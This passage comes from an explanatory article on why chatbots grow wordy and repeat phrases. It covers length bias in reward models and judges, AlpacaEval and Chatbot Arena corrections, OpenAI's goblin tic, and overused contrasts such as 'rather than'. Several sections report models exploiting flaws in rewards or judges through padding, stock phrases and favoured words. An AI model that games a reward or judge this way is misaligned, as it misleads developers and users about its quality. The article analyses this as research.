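The paper's argument about testing doesn't depend on this. Researchers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but training can make answers outside that set common. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They construct four cases with identical scores on the fixed set. The cases differ only in the starting policy, but after training, one policy improves without side effects and another gets worse.

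They found a practical example when they tested Huang's method on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias. When the reward models were used to select the best of several answers, the correction improved some results and worsened others.

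The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections, including their own method from *One Bias After Another*, and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out such side effects. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user).

Sycophancy is on the list because it can also be linked to length. The team analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Replies that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A preference for short answers could therefore favour sycophancy, although the length penalty in the Llama experiment did not significantly change it.

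## Chatbot rankings that favoured long answers

Model judges produced most of the win rates in these length experiments, and they can favour long answers just as reward models do. The public rankings that developers used to compare chatbots had the same weakness. If a ranking favours length, a developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will tend to keep the wordier one, even if the reward model has no length bias.

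### AlpacaEval's model judge

AlpacaEval is an automatic test with 805 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so a model that matches the baseline scores 50 per cent.

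AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length, because people in its developers' data had also preferred longer answers. Then the test became a public leaderboard, and a single fixed judge is easier to exploit than a crowd of people. To measure how easy it was, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told models either to answer "with as much detail as possible" or to be concise without leaving out anything necessary. The table shows the win rates in per cent, before and after a correction for length.

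| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Without special instructions, Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 scored almost the same. Asking just one of them for more detail would have put it at least 7 points ahead of the other.

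### Setting the length difference to zero

Dubois and colleagues corrected for length much as OpenAI had in its summarisation experiment, with a logistic regression, here fitted to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model term + c × tanh(difference in length / s) + question term

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences in length, and c measures how strongly the judge's verdicts depend on these differences. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so each extra word counts for less as the difference grows. The question term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others.

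The regression can separate length from the model's general quality because the gap in length varies from question to question. Suppose the model term is −0.4, c is 1 and the question term is zero. When the model's answer is as long as the baseline's, the log-odds are −0.4 and the model wins 40 per cent of the time. When its answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term adds tanh(1), or about 0.76, and it wins 59 per cent of the time. At two standard deviations it wins 64 per cent. If its answers are usually one standard deviation longer, the raw win rate makes it look better than the baseline. Setting the length term to zero gives a win rate of 40 per cent, which shows that the model is worse than the baseline at equal length.

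With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied by about 10 points between the concise and the detailed instructions, instead of 41. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, gained 20 places on the leaderboard. A version of the open model Mistral that was trained with DPO, and whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, lost eight. The biggest losses were among open models that had been through RLHF. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with these models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias. It doesn't show that anyone exploited the bias on purpose, since preference training often lengthens answers.

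A simple correction would also have let developers cheat in a new way, by cutting nearly all answers to a few characters and leaving only the best at full length. The regression would then attribute the bad results to shortness. When the researchers did this to a set of GPT-4 answers, the estimated win rate rose from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. A penalty on large values of c reduced it to 12.2 per cent.

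Dubois and colleagues checked the corrected ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Among the 38 models on both lists, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which means a model's two ranks typically differ by about 2.2 places instead of 3.8. The evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and it comes from a single wording of the judge's instructions, though the wording can affect the verdicts.

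Arena voters liked long answers too, and the site's ranking did not yet correct for this. The closer match therefore suggests that AlpacaEval had given length more weight than the voters did, but it can't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced a correction called style control, which they describe in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds four features of the answers to the formula: their length and their numbers of headers, lists and passages in bold. For each feature, the operators divide the difference between the answers by the total:

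(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33, while comparing 520 tokens with 500 gives only 0.02, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The operators then put the features on a common scale so that their coefficients are comparable.

| Feature | Coefficient with all four features | Coefficient without length |
|---|---|---|
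| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 |

If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of that size wins 56 per cent of votes between otherwise equal answers. The same advantage in lists wins 51 per cent. The formatting coefficients are much larger when length is left out, so lists and headers seem more appealing than they are largely because answers with them tend to be long.

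Style control lowered Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Correcting for length alone had nearly the same effect on Grok-2 mini. It raised Claude 3 Opus only two places, while correcting for formatting alone raised it eight, so a feature with a small coefficient can still matter for a model whose style is unusual.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

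The preference for length remained stable when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) added emoji and tone to the analysis. Length had a coefficient of 0.238. No other feature exceeded 0.05 in either direction, and the coefficient for emoji was slightly negative. Other rankings have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's ranking by human votes adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

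### The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version ranked second, or fifth with style control. Several testers found that Maverick performed quite differently on other platforms.

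The Arena's operators then published more than 2,000 of the votes with the prompts and answers. The experimental model's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with many emoji. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operators said that Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected and should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also announced changes to their rules.

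According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this was a "chat optimized version" that also performed well on the Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained its models on test questions, and attributed the uneven quality elsewhere to early problems with the software that ran them. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. But Meta did not say that the result didn't apply to the model people could download.

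On 12 April the released version ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautions that the differences in score between models were often marginal, so a gap of 30 places may reflect a small difference in score. Even so, style control had moved the experimental version down by only three places. Either length and formatting explain just a small part of the gap between the two versions, or the correction is too weak. Voters may also have preferred the content of the experimental version's answers.

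### Do longer answers win because they say more?

A correction for length is unfair if the extra words are useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* therefore divides an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length.

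To vary desirability alone, the researchers had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions in different ways while keeping the information mass about the same. Pasting an answer three times in a row tripled its length but added no information, and its win rate against the ordinary answers fell below 50 per cent. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, so the judge was not rewarding length alone. However, the measure of information, a form of entropy, counts useless details as well as useful ones. Any useless details it counts have to be treated as lowering desirability, which makes the division between desirability and information mass hard to disprove.

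The researchers also asked GPT-4 for answers of particular lengths. Its win rate rose from 21 per cent for answers of up to 200 words to 71 per cent for 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67 per cent for 800 to 1,000. The judge favoured longer answers up to a length well beyond what most questions need.

The paper's alternative to Dubois's correction is AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to every question, each in a different 200-word length range. To test the method, 25 technology workers compared answers that GPT-4 had written under three different instructions. The table shows these answers' win rates as percentages.

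| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, usual reference | Judge, usual reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, reference of similar length | Judge, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

People disliked the concise answers even more than the judge did, so the preference for detail is not just a flaw in model judges. Length control estimates what the win rates would be if the answers were equally long. The researchers conclude that it is unreliable because its win rates are as much as 24 points away from people's verdicts on answers of different lengths. Against people's verdicts on answers of similar length, which is the fairer comparison, the gaps are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. AdapAlpaca still comes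 closer, within about a point each time. However, its length bands are so wide that a 40-word answer can be compared with a 150-word reference, so some of the concise answers' losses may still be due to length.

The method also estimates how much of the benefit of preference training comes from length. DPO lengthened the answers of three open models, called Tülu 2, by 39 to 45 per cent. It raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval, and by 7.0 points when the reference answers were of similar length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Roughly two thirds to five sixths of the gain in these models therefore remained when length was about equal. That is far more than the 2 per cent that Singhal's team found on WebGPT, but the figures measure different things, since theirs is based on a reward model's score rather than win rate.

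### Excess length on questions that need a short answer

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, largely avoid the question of whether extra words add information. Their test, YapBench, uses only prompts for which a very short reply is enough. It has 304 of them: 126 simple factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code and 60 unclear messages, such as "42" or a row of dots. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest reply that they considered correct, clear and sufficient. The excess length is then

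excess = length of the model's reply − length of the shortest sufficient reply

in characters, or zero if the model's reply is shorter. For "Who wrote 1984?", the sufficient reply is "George Orwell", with 13 characters. "The novel 1984 was written by George Orwell." has 44, an excess of 31, so a small excess may be no more than a complete sentence. The overall score is the average of the median excess in the three categories. The table shows six of the 76 models tested.

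| Model | Unclear messages | Facts | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a relative of the model that OpenAI called "excessively verbose" in 2022, had the lowest score. This result depends heavily on the unclear messages. Without them, GPT-5 would have the lowest score, with an average excess of 15 characters compared with 25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The unclear messages are also the most debatable category, because suggesting a few possible meanings may help more than only asking the user to rephrase. It is harder to defend Gemini 3 Flash's reply to "42", which gave facts about molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie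 Robinson.

Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to have a slightly higher excess (r = 0.21). Borisov and colleagues take this as a sign that unwanted length is increasing over time. But release date accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend. The models also ran without a system prompt, unlike most commercial chatbots. The published scores end with models from late 2025, and the researchers add newer ones to an online leaderboard.

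Length has grown much more clearly on ordinary test questions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, from June 2026, cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output was growing about 2.2-fold a year in models without a separate reasoning phase and fivefold in reasoning models. Harder questions can justify longer answers, so this growth isn't necessarily padding. The paper's own tests, on small models that answer questions about images, suggest much of the length may be unnecessary. A model trained on data chosen for brevity was right 69.1 per cent of the time with about 30 tokens per answer, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B was right 70.4 per cent of the time with 1,284.

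## Repeated phrases: "I am a language model" and OpenAI's goblins

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it wrote that the model was wordy and overused certain phrases. Its one example of such a phrase was "restating that it's a language model trained by OpenAI". OpenAI blamed both problems on the same two causes, but a preference for long answers can explain only why a model adds sentences, not why it keeps adding the same one.

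OpenAI has not published an investigation of this phrase. Its description of the training suggests where the phrase could have come from, but each explanation includes a step that OpenAI did not document.

| Possible source | Documented by OpenAI | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Trainers wrote the assistant's side of conversations, with suggestions from a model | Many of these replies contained the phrase |
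| Rewards for caution | Training for caution made the model decline questions it could answer | Raters preferred refusals that contained the phrase |
| Reinforcement learning | Overoptimisation contributed to the overused phrases | The reward model scored this phrase too highly |

The demonstrations are the most likely source of the exact wording. The GPT-3.5 model finished training before ChatGPT existed, so its pretraining text probably contained few chatbot replies that named OpenAI as their maker. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen wording that the model already sometimes produces, so the phrase must have come from an earlier stage.

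Rewards for caution could then have made the phrase common. A rater who sees one refusal may think the chatbot is being honest and helpful when it explains what it is. The rater doesn't see how often the explanation recurs, just as the model judge missed identical openings in stories for different prompts.

### ChatGPT's phrases in other companies' models

In December 2023 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request because it went against "OpenAI's use case policy". According to The Week (2023), the user who posted the refusal suggested that xAI might be using OpenAI's code. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin denied this. In a 9 December statement reproduced by the Daily Dot, he wrote that the web was "full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up in Grok's training data. He called the problem very rare.

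Copied program code would be an odd explanation anyway, because a chatbot's sentences come from its training text. Babuschkin's account is plausible, since people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for a year, and a model trained on those posts will learn that a chatbot's refusal often mentions OpenAI. But deliberately training Grok on ChatGPT's answers would probably have produced the same result, so a screenshot cannot show which happened. The Daily Dot reported that many people remained unconvinced.

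Other models have made similar mistakes. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) classifies several kinds of identity confusion, including when a model names OpenAI as its creator although another organisation developed it. The paper suggests that training data with many references to OpenAI can cause this.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 newer models about their identity, mostly indirectly, through stories, hypothetical situations and pictures. Some models gave a wrong identity in most conversations and others almost never did. In two model families, the newer version made far fewer errors than its predecessor, possibly because developers had trained it to state its identity correctly. The researchers chose prompts to provoke errors and pressed models that avoided the question, so the results don't show how often ordinary users see them.

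Krishna and Jain are interested in distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A model's false identity could come from distillation, but it could also come from text on the web.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a later habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. After that model's launch in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

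The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found that creature words were especially common for users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt described a playful mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions of the word as the average response without that personality.

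The prompt's instruction to be playful explains some of the difference, but the prompt didn't mention goblins. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards, using Codex, its programming tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

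Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. But an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playful answers. OpenAI doesn't describe testing whether the word itself raised the score, which it could have done by deleting the word from the answers and scoring them again. Either way, training would have made goblins more common, because reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a rewarded answer.

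### From one personality to the others

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 8,000 other answers mentioned a goblin at first, a fivefold rise in both rates would bring them to 5 in 100 and 5 in 8,000. Goblins would still be much rarer without the prompt.

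This is roughly what one would expect if training raised the word's log-odds by the same amount under every prompt. For a rare word, adding 1.6 to the log-odds multiplies the probability by about five, whatever it was before. The same parameters produce the answers for all personalities, so training that changes one can easily affect the others.

OpenAI also describes a second route, in which developers reuse some of the answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to do the same. That model then mentions goblins more often, and some of its answers can enter the training data too. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

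GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence that the habit had become independent of the personality. OpenAI never offered Nerdy with that model, but goblins and gremlins were more common in its answers than in GPT-5.4's, even with Nerdy answers excluded. The investigation lacks a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would show how many of the goblins the reward caused. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

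### Were the remedies superficial?

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. Nerdy accounted for two thirds of goblin mentions, so withdrawing it could alone have removed most of them from ChatGPT. For future training, the company removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI gave Codex an extra instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which is never to talk about goblins, other listed creatures or any animals unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. The Decoder also shows that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.

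Critics in an online discussion called the fix fairly superficial and said the real problem was that OpenAI did not understand its own reinforcement learning well enough. "Superficial" is a fair description of the Codex instruction, which suppresses the words without changing the model, but less so of the other measures, because removing the reward addresses the cause OpenAI had identified. Still, filtering for creature words only helps against those words, which OpenAI included in its first check because a researcher happened to notice them. The company says the investigation led to new tools for auditing model behaviour, which may help it find the next tic sooner.

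OpenAI does not explain why the reward favoured goblins. One critic suspected a well-known blog post that had called GPT-5 a "research goblin", but dropped the idea after learning that people had noticed the goblins months before the post appeared.

### A bonus for familiar text

OpenAI's explanation depends on a flaw in one reward. Repetition could also arise without such a flaw if raters prefer text that sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference typicality bias. The idea is based on findings from psychology that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process.

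As a measure of how familiar a text is, they use its log-probability under the model before preference training. The reward for an answer then has two parts:

r(x, y) = usefulness(x, y) + α × log π₀(y | x)

The number α measures how strongly raters favour familiar text. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r / β). Since exp((α / β) × log π₀) is π₀ raised to the power α/β, the result is

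π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

If several answers are equally useful, only the first factor distinguishes them. Training then raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them to add up to 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

Suppose a model can open an answer with any of eight equally good phrases. It uses one of them 30 per cent of the time and the other seven 10 per cent each. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3. The cube of 0.3 is 0.027 and the cube of 0.1 is 0.001, so the favourite's new share is

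0.027 / (0.027 + 7 × 0.001) = 0.79

The favourite rises from 30 to 79 per cent, and each of the others falls to about 3 per cent. This shift comes from only a slight preference among the raters. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they would choose the favourite over one of the others 55 per cent of the time.

### How large is the bias?

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the answer with the higher log-probability per token also tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each plus or minus 0.07.

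The bias is therefore well above zero, but part of α could reflect a reasonable preference for good writing. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and well-written text may also be more probable.

These values are also hard to put into the formula, because it uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens, whereas a log-probability per token is normally the average. In an answer of 200 tokens, a bonus of 0.57 on the average equals a bonus of 0.57 / 200, or about 0.003, on the sum. With β at 0.05, the power is then about 1.06, and the favourite phrase in the example would rise only from 30 to 31 per cent. In an answer of two tokens, the power would be 6.7, and the model would choose the favourite almost every time. On this reading, typicality bias could easily make a model name the same US state every time, but the measured value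 is too small to explain a stock phrase in a long answer.

The bias also can't explain the goblins. Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 makes common wording more common and rare wording rarer, and mentions of goblins were already rare. Something else has to reward an unusual word before a model starts using it habitually.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, but finds that answers don't always lose variety. Depending on the model and the data, they can also be more varied than the answers the model is meant to match.

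Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. When they asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it said each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. When they asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. In creative writing, this method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request.

Asking for probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for many answers. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers and the request with probabilities covered 87.2 per cent. When the instructions were in the system prompt, the figures were 76.3 and 77.6 per cent. The position of the instructions mattered more than whether they asked for probabilities.

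### "Delve", "nuanced" and the taste of raters

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University looked for the reason chatbots overuse particular words. They started with 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had become much more common in scientific abstracts, probably because scientists were using chatbots. They found no evidence for several explanations, including the training text and the choice of algorithm, but human feedback remained a candidate. A model trained on human preferences gave abstracts with these words a higher probability than its base model did.

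In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of a small Llama model continue the first halves. One version was from before instruction and preference training, and the other was from after it. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. The increase for "nuanced" is more than 8,000 per cent, but that percentage means little because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the whole sample. The later version had also been through other kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

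They therefore tested whether people like these words. For each of 30 topics, they chose two abstracts of nearly equal length by the same model, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Excluding careless participants left 4,039 choices. In 52.4 per cent of these, participants preferred the abstract with more of the words.

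The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between topics, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50 per cent, which is the relevant comparison. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the result only 1.5 standard errors above 50 per cent. A difference of that size could well be due to chance.

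If the preference is real, it could still have a large effect. A win rate of 52.4 per cent corresponds to a log-odds advantage of 0.096. With β at 0.05, the ideal policy would have almost seven times the starting policy's odds of writing the version with more of these words.

"Nuanced" does not fit the explanation, however. It showed the largest increase in the Llama model, but participants preferred the version with more of the suspect words only 46.6 per cent of the time when that version contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Participants may already have come to associate the word with chatbots, as Juzek and Ward suggest, or the developers' raters may have had different tastes.

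### "Not X but Y"

Many readers now recognise chatbot writing by a sentence pattern, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) identifies the pattern as a form of a classical figure in which speakers correct themselves for effect, and compares texts by three Claude models with human writing in seven genres. The table shows how often the pattern appears per 10,000 words.

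| Genre | People | Claude models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

The models used the rhetorical figure more than twice as often as people did in speeches, but only about a sixth as often in informal answers, where people frequently qualify what they say. Boggia concludes that models have learned the figure but not where it belongs.

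He acknowledges that the statistics are weak. A strict correction for seven comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.007, and none of the results comes close. The human speeches are also old, and include some by Lincoln and Jefferson.

The counting method also makes the findings less reliable, especially the underuse. In a check on Italian texts, 82 per cent of the program's matches in model writing were genuine corrections, but only 17 per cent were in human writing, where "not" and "but" often occur together for other reasons. If the same shares applied to the English texts, informal answers would contain 1.4 genuine uses by people and 1.1 by the models, so the gap would nearly disappear. In speeches, the models' excess would grow from about twofold to elevenfold. These estimates are rough because Boggia did not check the English program, but they make the overuse more credible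 than the underuse.

He blames preference training for the pattern but acknowledges that he did not test this. He found that adding one line to the prompt asking Claude to avoid it reduced its frequency by about 70 per cent in Italian speeches and essays.

### Is the contrast needed?

A count can't show whether a particular contrast is useful. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined usefulness for the equivalent pattern in Mandarin, which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. Claude labelled 307 of the models' uses with a decision tree, based on whether anything in the context suggests the rejected idea and whether rejecting it tells the reader something new. The researchers audited the labels. Only four uses were wrong, but 52.8 per cent were unnecessary, compared with 33.3 per cent of 33 human uses.

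One model wrote that Lionel Messi's World Cup title came "not because he finally won" but because of two decades of sacrifice. Nobody had suggested that the title was merely a matter of winning, and a team does get the title by winning the final. A model judge called the sentence's logic slightly odd but still preferred it to a version without "not because he finally won".

Peng and colleagues found the same tendency more widely. Three of five reward models usually scored "not X, but Y" above "Y, not X", even where the contrast was unnecessary. Two model judges chose versions that kept the contrast more often than versions that deleted it, and did so about as strongly when nothing in the context called for it. A chatbot trained on such judgments would learn to use the pattern whether or not the context called for it.

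### Research papers and "rather than"

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied a related expression, "rather than", in papers from their own field, natural language processing. Its frequency rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. "Instead of", which can often replace it, became less common over the same period, so the rise was not just part of a general increase in contrasts.

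Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from and marked those that annoyed them. Each marked at most 2 per cent of the uses from 2019, but one marked 8 per cent of those from 2026 and the other 12 per cent. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, and both had expected the newer ones to be worse. A typical 2026 paper contains six uses. If each has an 11.5 per cent chance of annoying a reader, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.885⁶, or 52 per cent.

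The researchers also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real papers. The table shows how often "rather than" appeared in first drafts based on papers from 2019. The GPT models worked from 200 papers, and the other models worked from 45 of those 200.

| Writer | "Rather than" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 |
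| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 |
| Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 0.09 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final version | 0.04 |

When GPT-6 Sol revised its papers after a critical review, it used "rather than" slightly less, but its use of another contrast, "X, not Y", rose from 1.23 to 1.77 per 1,000 words. It rarely swapped one form for the other within a sentence. Even so, a developer who filters out one phrase, as OpenAI did with its creature words, should check whether similar ones become more common.

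### Does preference training cause the pattern?

Zamaraeva and colleagues found that raters in public preference data favoured answers with "rather than", after allowing for length. They also had open reward models score otherwise identical sentences with and without the contrast, and those with it scored higher. The same kind of test would have shown whether OpenAI's reward favoured the word "goblin" itself.

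Telling models to be honest also made them use the expression more often. That fits one of the most annoying types in the study, a disclaimer about the writer's own work, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit develops because such a disclaimer can seem careful in a single answer, and a rater who compares two answers doesn't see how often the model repeats it elsewhere.

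The training stages provide only mixed support. In Tülu 3, an open model with a version released after each stage, the use of "rather than" did not clearly rise with preference training. But Peng and colleagues found that, in Mandarin, supervised fine-tuning made "not X, but Y" more frequent in all five open model families they tested, and DPO raised its frequency further in both families that had a DPO version, including Tülu 3. In the preference data for Tülu 3, the pattern was also 14.7 per cent more likely to appear in preferred answers than in rejected ones.

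The two studies looked at different languages and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. But even the open model that used the Mandarin pattern most used it only about 1.5 times as often as people, less than any of the five commercial models. Public preference data may therefore push models in the same direction as the commercial ones, but it has produced a much smaller excess. Peng and colleagues propose testing this directly by training copies of one model on the same preference pairs, with the contrast edited out of some of them, and comparing how often each copy uses it.

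## Telling a model to be brief: the Claude Code word limit

Correcting a reward model changes a chatbot's answers only after further training. A developer who wants shorter answers sooner can add an instruction to the system prompt. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool, and withdrew the instruction four days later because the quality of the tool's work had dropped.

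Claude Code works on a task in many steps. At each step the model can make a tool call, a request for the surrounding software to do something such as open a file or run a test. The software adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues. The model often writes a sentence or two between tool calls about what it has found, and a response for the user at the end.

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic explained that Claude Opus 4.7 was noticeably wordier than its predecessor. The wordiness made the model "smarter on hard problems" but also used more tokens. Anthropic tried to reduce it through training, product design and the system prompt. One new line in the prompt told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

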